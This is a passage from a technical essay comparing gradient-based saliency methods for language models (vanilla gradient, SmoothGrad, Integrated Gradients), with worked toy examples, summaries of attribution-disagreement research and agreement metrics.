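In the first row both inputs are necessary, so removing either one eliminates the whole effect, and the method counts that effect twice. In the second row either input is enough, so the method gives neither any credit. This is saturation again, this time between words, and it could occur in a review that calls a film both "hideous" and "awful".

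Enguehard also says that the sequential method does not preserve symmetry, but the example in the appendix does not show this. If a model treats two positions alike and both contain the same word, masking either one lowers the score by the same amount.

### The straight line in current decoders

Enguehard, Sanyal and Ren, and Sinha Roy and Kundu all ran their tests on relatives of BERT, where the zero vector is easy to avoid as a baseline. In decoders it is often the default, and it has the further problem that most of the change in a token's rescaled vector can occur near the start of the path. The first layer of Llama and many similar models rescales each token's vector to a standard size. It adds a small constant to the mean squared coordinate, takes the square root, and divides the vector by the result. If the coordinates have a typical size of 0.02 and the constant is 0.00001, the rescaled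 vector reaches 54% of its final length a tenth of the way from zero to the embedding. The second half of the path adds less than 4%.

Much of the change that the first layer responds to therefore happens close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps provide few samples. With 20 steps, only two fall in the first tenth of the path. Adding points near the baseline would reduce the integration error, but the scores would still depend heavily on how the model responds to vectors far shorter than any real embedding.

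*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients, computed at 20 points, with gradient times input on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It sets the highest-scoring tokens to zero vectors and measures the change in the correct token's log-probability, where a larger fall is better. On passages that require long-range context, the average change for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was −0.69 for Integrated Gradients and −1.12 for gradient times input. The two methods were almost level on the Qwen models. On a translation task with the larger Gemma model, Integrated Gradients did better, at −1.34 against −1.17. Averaging gradients along the line from baseline to input can therefore give worse results than using the gradient at the input alone. With only 20 points, some of the shortfall may be integration error, which a completeness check would reveal.

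## Why the three methods rank the same tokens differently

A disagreement between saliency methods is easiest to follow in a model small enough to work out by hand. In this constructed example, a text has three tokens, A, B and C, and each embedding is a single number: $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = \pi/10 \approx 0.314$. The target score is

$$S = \big[1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)\big] + 0.2\,b + 0.05\sin(20c)$$

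The first term is the function used above to illustrate saturation. It rises with a slope of 1 until $a = 1$ and then stays at 1. The second term is a straight line. The third is a sine wave that adds or subtracts at most 0.05. At the actual input, $20c = 2\pi$ and the sine is zero, so the score is $1 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2$.

All three methods explain the same target score and use the same token reduction. When each embedding is a single number, this reduction multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero for every token.

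### One score, three rankings

Each token's slope depends only on its own embedding:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 1 \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial b} = 0.2 \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial c} = 0.05 \times 20\cos(20c) = \cos(20c)$$

The **vanilla gradient** uses the slopes at the actual input, which are 0 for A, 0.2 for B and $\cos(2\pi) = 1$ for C. Multiplying them by the embeddings gives A a score of 0, B 0.2 and C 0.314.

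In SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.5$, token A's slope is 1 only in noisy copies where $2 + \varepsilon$ falls below 1. This requires noise more than two standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of 0.0228. The average slope is therefore 0.0228, and A's score is $2 \times 0.0228 = 0.046$. Token B keeps its slope of 0.2 in every copy. For token C, averaging over the Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine by $e^{-(20\sigma)^2/2} = e^{-50}$, so the score is effectively zero.

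**Integrated Gradients.** Token A's average slope along the path from the baseline is 0.5, as before, so A scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Token B again scores 0.2. Token C's slope along the path is $\cos(2\pi\alpha)$, which averages zero over one full cycle, so C scores 0. The token scores add up to 1.2, the difference between the model's score for the input and its score of 0 for the baseline, as completeness requires.

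| Method | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.314 | C |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.046 | 0.2 | 0.000 | B |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | A |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Token A accounts for most of the score, but a small change in it has no effect at this input. Token C contributes nothing overall, but the score is on a steep part of the ripple here. Token B has the same slope everywhere, so it scores 0.2 with every method. It ranks first under SmoothGrad only because the noise is large enough to average out the ripple but too small to reach the region where changing A still affects the score.

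### Changing one setting at a time

With other noise levels, SmoothGrad can produce either of the other two rankings:

| $\sigma$ | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.308 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.2 | 0.000 | B |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.2 | 0.000 | A |

At $\sigma = 1$, A falls below 1 whenever the noise is more than one standard deviation below its mean. This happens in 15.9% of copies, so A's SmoothGrad score is $2 \times 0.159 = 0.317$. A user who tried only this setting would conclude that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients agree. But the noise's standard deviation is half the size of A's embedding and more than three times the size of C's.

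The baseline has just as strong an effect. If A's baseline value is 1 instead of 0, its path runs from 1 to 2, where the slope is zero, so A's score drops from 1 to 0 and B ranks first. The completeness check passes with either baseline, because the model already outputs 1 at the new baseline and the scores only need to add up to the remaining 0.2.

The figures for SmoothGrad so far assume unlimited samples. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 30 samples, the number Ding and Koehn used, no copy brings A below 1 in about half of all runs ($0.9772^{30} \approx 0.50$), so A scores exactly 0. In most of the other runs, a single copy falls below 1 and A scores 0.067. The ripple doesn't cancel exactly either, so C's score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.04. In roughly a quarter of runs, C ranks above A, although A would rank higher with enough samples.

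### Where each method reads the gradient

With a zero baseline and the same token reduction, all three scores have the form

$$\text{score}_i = e_i \cdot \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\big[\nabla_i S(P)\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $\nabla_i S$ is its gradient, and $Q$ is the set of inputs at which the method evaluates that gradient. For the vanilla gradient, $Q$ contains only the actual input. For SmoothGrad, it contains copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and for Integrated Gradients, it is the straight line from zero to the input. The methods can disagree only if the gradient differs between these inputs.

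Saturation is one reason the methods rank the same tokens differently. Sarpong and Commey use a smooth example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where Integrated Gradients attributes the function's full rise of 0.993 to $x$ and gradient times input attributes 0.034.

The same function shows that SmoothGrad doesn't correct for saturation the way Integrated Gradients does. SmoothGrad's expected value is $0.034 \times e^{25\sigma^2/2}$, which is 0.77 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 3.03 for $\sigma = 0.6$. The second value is three times the function's entire rise from 0 to 1. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, some noisy copies land below the baseline of zero, where the function is much steeper than anywhere on the path Integrated Gradients uses.

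The other reason the rankings differ is that gradients can fluctuate over small changes in the input. Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme form, gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary between nearby inputs almost like white noise. Integrated Gradients can never give C more than 0.05 in either direction, because the score for a term that depends on one token is the term's net change along the path. SmoothGrad also removes the ripple if its noise is wide enough to cover several cycles. Both methods therefore handle fluctuation, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ only Integrated Gradients averages over inputs far enough away to handle A's saturation.

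Two rankings can also differ because their scores are in different units, even when the gradient is the same everywhere, as in the example of the two investments. Comparing the norm of a vanilla gradient with the summed scores of Integrated Gradients has this problem, because the norm measures sensitivity and the summed scores measure contribution. In the three-token example, the units don't change the rankings. If the scores aren't multiplied by the embedding, the vanilla gradient gives 0, 0.2 and 1, SmoothGrad gives 0.023, 0.2 and 0, and Integrated Gradients gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so each method's top token is the same as before.

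### Tokens that work together

No token in the example affects another token's slope. In a Transformer this is never the case, since attention multiplies vectors from different tokens together. Such interactions can change a ranking without any saturation or ripple. Take

$$S = x_1 x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$$

with all three embeddings equal to 1. The first two tokens matter only as a pair.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
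|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| SmoothGrad, any $\sigma$ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The slope for token 1 is $x_2$, which is 1 at the input. SmoothGrad gives the same value because the noise on token 2 averages to zero. Along the path from the baseline, $x_2$ grows from 0 to 1 together with $x_1$, so the average slope is 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore splits the joint effect of tokens 1 and 2 between them, so token 3 moves from last place to first. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad count the joint effect twice, as Sequential Integrated Gradients does.

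The gap between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients widens as more tokens interact. If the output is the product of $k$ token embeddings, all equal to 1, each token gets 1 from gradient times input and $1/k$ from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients could therefore rank every word in a five-word phrase below a single moderately useful word, even if the phrase has no effect when any of its words is missing.

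It is unclear which division is right, and perhaps none is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that an attribution with one number per feature cannot represent even some extremely simple functions that have a single group of what the paper calls correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for that approach. In the example, the pair would get 1 and token 3 would get 0.7. For a real sentence, a person or an algorithm would first have to find the groups.

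### When the three methods must agree

Suppose the target score is linear in the embeddings, so that for some weight vectors $w_i$ and a constant $k$,

$$S(E) = k + \sum_i w_i \cdot e_i$$

The gradient for token $i$ is then $w_i$ at every input. The vanilla gradient gives the score $w_i \cdot e_i$. SmoothGrad averages $n$ copies of the same vector $w_i$, so it gives $w_i \cdot e_i$ for any noise level and even for a single sample. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives

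$$(e_i - 0) \cdot \int_0^1 w_i \, d\alpha = w_i \cdot e_i$$

and any number of steps computes this integral exactly. All three methods therefore agree, token by token.

Even when the model is linear, Integrated Gradients with a baseline vector $b_i$ for each token gives $w_i \cdot (e_i - b_i)$, which can rank the tokens differently from $w_i \cdot e_i$. If SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the noisy embedding instead of the clean one, its scores equal $w_i \cdot e_i$ only on average.

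The target must also be linear. If every logit is linear in the embeddings, so is the difference between two logits, but the log-probability is not, because softmax is nonlinear. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the probability is an increasing function of the logit difference, so its gradient at any input is a positive number times the same vector $w$. The three methods then give scores of different sizes but the same ranking. With a larger vocabulary, the competing tokens' probabilities change from input to input, so the gradient can change direction and the methods can rank the input tokens differently.

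Language models are far from linear as a whole, but the methods can still nearly agree on a prediction. The vanilla gradient nearly agrees with SmoothGrad if the gradient is almost constant across the noisy copies, and with Integrated Gradients if the gradient is almost constant along the path.

### Each method as a best linear fit

Han and colleagues turn this observation into a general account. Every method, they argue, replaces the model near the input $x$ with a linear function, and the methods differ in what "near" means and in how they measure the quality of the fit. The proof for SmoothGrad, whose neighbourhood is Gaussian, is short. The weights $w$ that minimise

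$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \big\| \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - w \big\|^2$$

are the average of the gradients, just as the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. For SmoothGrad, $x_\xi$ is the input plus the noise $\xi$.

For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies the input instead. Each coordinate $x_i$ becomes $\xi_i x_i$, and by the chain rule the slope with respect to $\xi_i$ is $x_i$ times the model's slope at that point. The best-fitting weight is therefore $x_i$ times an average slope. If all the multipliers share one random value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the points lie on the line from zero to the input and the result is exactly Integrated Gradients. Independent multipliers would spread the points throughout the box between zero and the input, giving a different method. If the shared multiplier is drawn from a range just below 1, the result approaches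 gradient times input as that range narrows toward 1.

| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Gaussian noise added, with $\sigma$ shrinking to zero |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 |

Every row uses the same loss, the squared difference between gradients. Han and colleagues also fit four gradient-free methods into the scheme, including LIME and occlusion (removing one feature at a time), which compare outputs instead of gradients.

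Han and colleagues call their result that no linear explanation fits a nonlinear model everywhere a no-free-lunch theorem. Write $\ell(f, g, x)$ for the loss of explanation $g$ at input $x$, and let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

The quantity $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case loss that any explanation in the class $\mathcal{G}$, for instance the class of linear functions, can achieve. By the theorem, however well an explanation in the class fits in one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. Han and colleagues prove this by taking the input where the explanation fits worst. The loss there is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ by definition, so a neighbourhood that stretches from $x$ to this input contains a point with the required loss.

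Token A illustrates the theorem. On the range from 0 to 2, its slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. A single slope of 0.5 minimizes the worst-case squared error, which is 0.25 in both halves, so $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0.25$. The vanilla gradient's slope of 0 is exact around $a = 2$ but has a squared error of 1 below $a = 1$. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope, 0.5, which minimizes the worst-case error but is not the true slope anywhere on the path.

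The theorem applies to any kind of model and input. It requires only that the loss be zero exactly when the explanation and the model agree across the neighbourhood (up to a constant, for losses based on gradients). This generality makes its conclusion weak. The second neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about, and for a linear model $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero, which makes the theorem trivial. Nor does the theorem imply that all methods are equally good for a given purpose. Han and colleagues point out that fixing the neighbourhood and the loss determines the best explanation.

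Han and colleagues propose choosing a method with a test called model recovery, which requires that an explanation of a linear model return the model's weights. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad pass. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the input, so Han and colleagues recommend them for continuous data only after removing that multiplication. For discrete data, they consider methods with continuous noise invalid, and they find none of the eight methods suitable when features can take more than two values.

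This advice is hard to apply to text. It would rule out all three methods if the inputs are taken to be words, which are discrete, but allow them if the inputs are taken to be the continuous embeddings that the methods differentiate with respect to. The recovery test also depends on a prior choice about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how much each token contributed has no reason to remove the multiplication by the input.

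Their experiments support the claim that the choice of test decides which method looks best. They took a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. A method did better if the prediction changed less. When they set these features to zero, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

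But the result may have as much to do with units as with neighbourhoods, because the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad were not multiplied by the input. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the neighbourhood makes no difference to it. The two tests would still favour different scores, because setting a feature to zero changes the output by $w \times x$, while adding noise changes it in proportion to $w$ alone.

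### Grouping methods by what they measure

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, start from the view that an ideal method gives scores proportional to $w \times x$ for a linear model, because its purpose is to divide the prediction among the features. By this standard, the vanilla gradient fails in the linear case that Han and colleagues use to recommend it. The two groups agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether an attribution should report the prediction's sensitivity to a feature or the feature's contribution to the prediction.

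Koenen and Wright sort the methods into four groups:

| Group | Methods | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope |
| Fixed-reference | Both of these multiplied by the input | Contribution compared with zero, estimated from local slopes |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients | Contribution compared with a chosen baseline |
| Shapley-based | Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines | Contribution compared with the average prediction |

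The choice of token reduction can therefore change which group a method belongs to. SmoothGrad belongs to the first group when it is used with a norm, but to the second when it is used with the dot product, as Ding and Koehn did.

A simple regression from Koenen and Wright shows what the groups mean. They generated data in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, with $X_2$ averaging 2, and trained a network on it. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, $X_2$ has a slope of 1. When $X_2$ equals its average, its contribution is 2 compared with zero, and 0 compared with the average. Depending on which of these three values they use, a reader could call $X_2$ moderately important, the most important feature or irrelevant without making a calculation error.

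Larger simulations with 12 features tested how closely each feature's scores followed its true effect from one case to the next. For the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, the correlations scattered around zero. This is almost inevitable for linear effects, where the slope stays the same while the effect varies with the feature's value. Gradient times input did well on linear effects and much worse on nonlinear ones. Integrated Gradients with the average as its baseline did well on both. But when the task was only to separate 10 features that mattered from 10 that didn't, the vanilla gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects, and Integrated Gradients with a single baseline had clear weaknesses.

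Koenen and Wright's conclusion that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement goes beyond their evidence. Their data had no interactions between features, so their experiments could not show disagreement caused by interactions. They also measured agreement with a correlation that ignores shifts and changes of scale, which removes much of what reorders the tokens within a single text. In the three-token example, all the methods use a baseline of zero, implicitly or explicitly, and still rank different tokens first. Their conclusion seems right for additive models with mild curvature, but language models have strong interactions and saturation, so where a method evaluates the gradient should also matter.

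### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

The explanations so far assume that each score answers some question well. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examine a question users often have: how would the model's output respond if a feature changed? Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and satisfies the linearity axiom, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

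The theorem also requires the class of models to contain enough piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Within such a class, a rule might use the attribution scores to choose between two competing hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For any such rule, the guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin also achieves.

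Token C shows why. If we replace $+0.05\sin(20c)$ with $-0.05\sin(20c)$, the slope at the input changes from 1 to −1, so a slight increase in $c$ lowers the score instead of raising it. But the sine term is zero at both the baseline and the input in either version, so Integrated Gradients gives 1, 0.2 and 0 for both models. A rule that uses only these scores to predict whether a slight increase in $c$ raises or lowers the score must answer "raises" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right with probability $q$ for the first model and $1 - q$ for the second, so its average accuracy across the two models is 1/2.

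In any sufficiently flexible model, the gradient at the input can change without changing any token's Integrated Gradients score. Let $r$ be a function of one token's embedding that is zero at both the baseline and the actual input but has any chosen slope at the input. By linearity, adding $r$ to the target score adds the Integrated Gradients scores for $r$ to the original ones. Completeness makes the scores for $r$ sum to zero, and tokens that $r$ does not depend on get zero, so the remaining token gets zero too.

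Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. One is algorithmic recourse, such as telling a person who was refused a loan which change would lead to approval. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. A high or low Integrated Gradients score may not help with either task. Token A scores 1 even though a small change in it has no effect, and the model responds to C, which scores 0.

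The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, since the slopes then follow from the scores. It also does not cover the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad, because neither is complete. The vanilla gradient distinguishes the two versions of token C, with scores of 0.314 and −0.314, but it is reliable only for very small changes. Raising $c$ by 0.157, half a cycle of the ripple, leaves the model's score unchanged, whereas the slope predicts a rise of 0.157.

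The theorem also describes the worst case. A trained model may be far smoother than the functions in the proof, in which case the scores could be informative in practice. As a direct alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can do better than many attribution methods. *Sum-of-Parts* criticises their paper for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair given this advice.

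The theorem shows that attribution methods with two particular properties can fail at a particular kind of inference. It does not compare methods with each other, and it would hold even if every method in use gave the same scores. Some descriptions of the theorem are looser. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, so that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

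Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the vanilla gradient at one input is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. This means that the functions with the same prediction and the same explanation at the input must form a less complex set than all the functions with the same prediction there. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, a standard measure from learning theory. The gradient fails this test because a function with the right slope at that input can still do almost anything elsewhere.

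The gradient becomes informative if the model is known to have low slopes and low curvature, or if someone vouches that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This standard is demanding, since even without such assurance a gradient rules out every function with a different slope at the input. But it is reasonable, because without some evidence that a language model behaves smoothly around a sentence, a vanilla-gradient map describes only that exact sentence.

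### Different questions or wrong answers?

Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. By the same reasoning, they accept that scores change with the baseline, but consider it a failure to leave the baseline unstated or to present the result as the only valid one. Han and colleagues similarly explain disagreement by the different neighbourhoods and losses the methods use.

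Some disagreements come from errors in the scores rather than from the methods answering different questions. When a SmoothGrad run with 30 samples gives token A exactly 0 and the next run gives it 0.067, both runs are estimating the same value, 0.046. When Integrated Gradients fails the completeness check because it used too few steps, its scores are inaccurate. Such errors are common enough in practice that one should rule them out before looking for a deeper reason.

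*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues the opposite, that many popular methods are wrong even when computed perfectly. Its argument is based on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other variables. Suppose that $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is a separate measurement of the same noise. The model $S = x_1 - x_2$ then recovers the signal. Gradients and Integrated Gradients both give $x_2$ a nonzero score, although $x_2$ by itself contains no information about the signal.

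Because this model is linear, the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients agree exactly under the conditions given above, so their agreement does not prove that a map shows what its reader is looking for. The score for $x_2$ is misleading if the map is meant to describe the data, but it is right if the map is meant to describe the model, since the model subtracts $x_2$ and its output would be worse without it. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears for a saliency map that is supposed to be faithful to a language model.

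Saying that the methods address different questions is a weak defence, because one can find a question for any formula, even if it is only what the formula returns. A question worth asking should make sense without mentioning the method, and one should be able to settle it by running the model. The vanilla gradient meets this standard, because one can shift an embedding slightly and measure the change in the score. SmoothGrad does too, because C-LIME estimates the same slopes from the model's outputs alone, although few people would want to know how a language model responds to noisy copies of its input.

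The case for Integrated Gradients is more mixed. Two runs of the model, on the input and the baseline, give the total that its scores should add up to. If the tokens don't interact, each token's score equals the drop in the target score when that token alone is reset to its baseline. In the three-token example, resetting A, B and C to zero one at a time lowers the target score by 1, 0.2 and 0. Integrated Gradients gives exactly these scores, while the vanilla gradient gives A zero. But in $x_1 x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$, the same resets lower the target score by 1, 1 and 0.7. Gradient times input matches these drops exactly, while Integrated Gradients wrongly ranks token 3 first. It splits the joint effect of the other two tokens into scores of 0.5 each, which no single reset produces.

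If the question is what effect removing a word has, a method can give the wrong answer, and which method does so depends on the model. Integrated Gradients comes closer to that effect when the model saturates, while gradient times input comes closer when the output depends on a product of two tokens. Language models contain both, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which ranking will be closer for a given sentence.

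## Measuring a disagreement and tracing its source

Two maps of the same prediction may differ only in the order of two nearly tied words, or they may have almost nothing in common. Measures of agreement quantify this difference. Most compare rankings instead of scores, because different methods give scores in different units. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that the scores of different methods are not directly comparable. Most cared whether two explanations name the same top features (21 of the 25), give them the same signs (19) and put them in the same order (18). Sixteen also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

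### Six measures on one pair of maps

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The invented scores below, for the prediction of "are", show how the measures work. The ranks are based on absolute value.

| Word | Map 1 | Rank | Map 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. | 0.10 | 5 | 0.06 | 6 |
| companies | 0.90 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 |
| wanting | −0.30 | 3 | −0.35 | 4 |
| to | 0.02 | 7 | 0.08 | 5 |
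| expand | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| in | 0.05 | 6 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Europe | 0.60 | 2 | −0.40 | 3 |

Four of the measures compare only the $k$ highest-ranked words of each map. Feature agreement is the share of these words that the maps have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both maps, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both.

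| Measure | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The other two measures cover all the words, or any set of words the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, and there are $n$ words, it is

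$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{7 \times 48} = 0.79$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both maps put in the same order. Here it is 17 of 21, or 0.81. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) uses Kendall's $\tau$, which also subtracts the share of pairs that the maps put in opposite order. Here $\tau$ is $(17 - 4)/21 = 0.62$.

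So a person could report almost any level of agreement for these two maps, from 0.25 to 1, without making a mistake.

### How the numbers mislead

A fixed $k$ can separate words that are nearly tied. In map 1, "wanting" is in the top three with a score of 0.30, while "expand" is not, with 0.25. If "expand" had scored 0.31, feature agreement at $k = 3$ would have been 1 instead of 0.67. Some agreement is also expected by chance. Two random rankings of $n$ words share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, which is 0.43 for three of seven words and 0.57 for four. At $k = n$, agreement is always 1.

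Rank agreement is very strict. If one map puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the other map's order, the two maps still share 10 of their 11 top words when $k = 11$. But their rank agreement is zero, because every shared word has moved down one place.

Correlations over all the tokens have the opposite problem, because they give unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones. Half of the 12 in the formula above comes from "U.S.", "to" and "in", whose scores never exceed 0.1. The effect grows with the length of the text. In a prompt of 100 tokens of which only five matter, $\tau$ is about 0.10 if two maps rank these five first in the same order and the other 95 in unrelated orders. If the maps rank the five first in opposite orders but agree on the other 95, $\tau$ is 0.996.

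Ranking the seven words by their signed scores instead of their absolute values lowers Spearman's coefficient from 0.79 to 0.36, mainly because "Europe" drops from third place to last in map 2. A map of norms has no signs, and software will treat all its scores as positive. Its sign agreement with a signed map therefore partly measures how many of the top words are positive in the signed map. For two maps of norms, sign agreement is the same as feature agreement.

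It is therefore best to report feature agreement at several values of $k$, each with the agreement expected by chance, and to include a correlation only as a supplement.

### Which gradient methods agree with each other

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods: the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Their tabular data came from COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They also used news sentences from AG News, which an LSTM (an older type of language network) classified by topic, and ImageNet photographs, which the network ResNet-18 classified.

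On the tabular data, the vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The other four pairings of these methods agreed much less. The methods in the second pair multiply by the input, and those in the first do not. The same pattern appeared even with logistic regression, where the gradient points in the same direction at every input. Evaluating the gradient at different points cannot change the order of such a model's features, so the disagreement must come from the multiplication.

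On the news sentences, with $k = 11$ (about a quarter of an average sentence), the vanilla gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, far above the 0.25 or so expected by chance. Gradient methods agreed with each other more than with LIME and KernelSHAP, but rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Sampling error probably explains little of this disagreement, since Krishna and colleagues used 500 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 500 steps for Integrated Gradients.

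For photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels, while the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 over whole regions of the image. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of these units affects how well methods agree. That is plausible, but the two pairs also use different methods, so the gap could come from the unit size, the methods or both.

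Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A single median does not show the difference between correlations of 0.001 and 0.90. In the study itself, 0.50 is the threshold below which a rank correlation counts as a non-trivial disagreement.

How closely the methods agree also depends on the type of model. Neely and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with other methods on DistilBERT and a bidirectional LSTM. One of these methods was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network. On IMDb film reviews, the Kendall correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.73 for the LSTM and 0.14 for DistilBERT. On SST-2, it was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

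Their results also contain a disagreement that may come mostly from numerical error. Grad-SHAP estimates an average of Integrated Gradients by sampling, so with padding as the only baseline, the two methods should converge to the same scores. On the LSTM they nearly did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 on the two sets of reviews, but on DistilBERT the correlations were 0.55 and 0.50. DistilBERT is the more nonlinear model, so too few samples or steps could explain its lower correlations.

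### Comparing phrases instead of words

Two methods may highlight different words within the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then compared six methods, including the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but not SmoothGrad.

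Some of the disagreement was systematic. Among 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", the vanilla gradient had the noun among its top four tokens in 99% of cases. In almost half of those, gradient times input had the determiner among its top four. About a tenth of the top tokens for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks. Kamp and colleagues suspect that these methods find roughly where a signal is, but not the exact token. The way each token's vector was reduced to a single score may also have contributed. The vanilla-gradient scores appear to have had no negative values, which suggests a norm was used, while gradient times input had both positive and negative scores.

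Kamp and colleagues therefore counted a phrase as selected if a method picked any token in it. They also replaced the fixed $k$ with a dynamic one, which selects every token whose score is higher than its neighbours' and above the average for the text. Their agreement measure gives each selected token 1 if both methods picked it and 0.5 if only one did, then averages these values, so two methods with no overlap score 0.5. With the dynamic $k$, agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random selections.

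The improvement for phrases is smaller than it looks. The random selections contained four tokens per text, but the dynamic rule chose between 4.5 and 7.3 on average, depending on the method, and larger selections overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues also shuffled each method's scores and compared the shuffled map with the original, using the same rule for $k$. The average agreement across the six methods was 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The actual agreement between methods is about 0.03 above these chance levels for both tokens and phrases, so most of the gain from comparing phrases seems to come from phrases being more likely to match by chance.

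Integrated Gradients agreed no more with any other method than with its own shuffled scores. A stricter rule kept only tokens that scored above the average of the positive scores, which left just 3.3 to 4.6 tokens per text. With this rule, all six methods beat their shuffled versions.

### Agreement as evidence of quality

Researchers have also used agreement to judge methods. A 2019 paper argued that attention weights are not explanations because they correlate weakly with gradient scores, and later work presented higher correlations as an improvement. Neely and colleagues object to this practice. On DistilBERT, hardly any two methods correlated well unless one was built on the other, so a new method can't reasonably be expected to correlate with them all. Maps that look similar can also rank words in unrelated orders. In one film review, nearly every method highlighted "technically", but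 the average $\tau$ across methods was 0.01. Finally, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank first.

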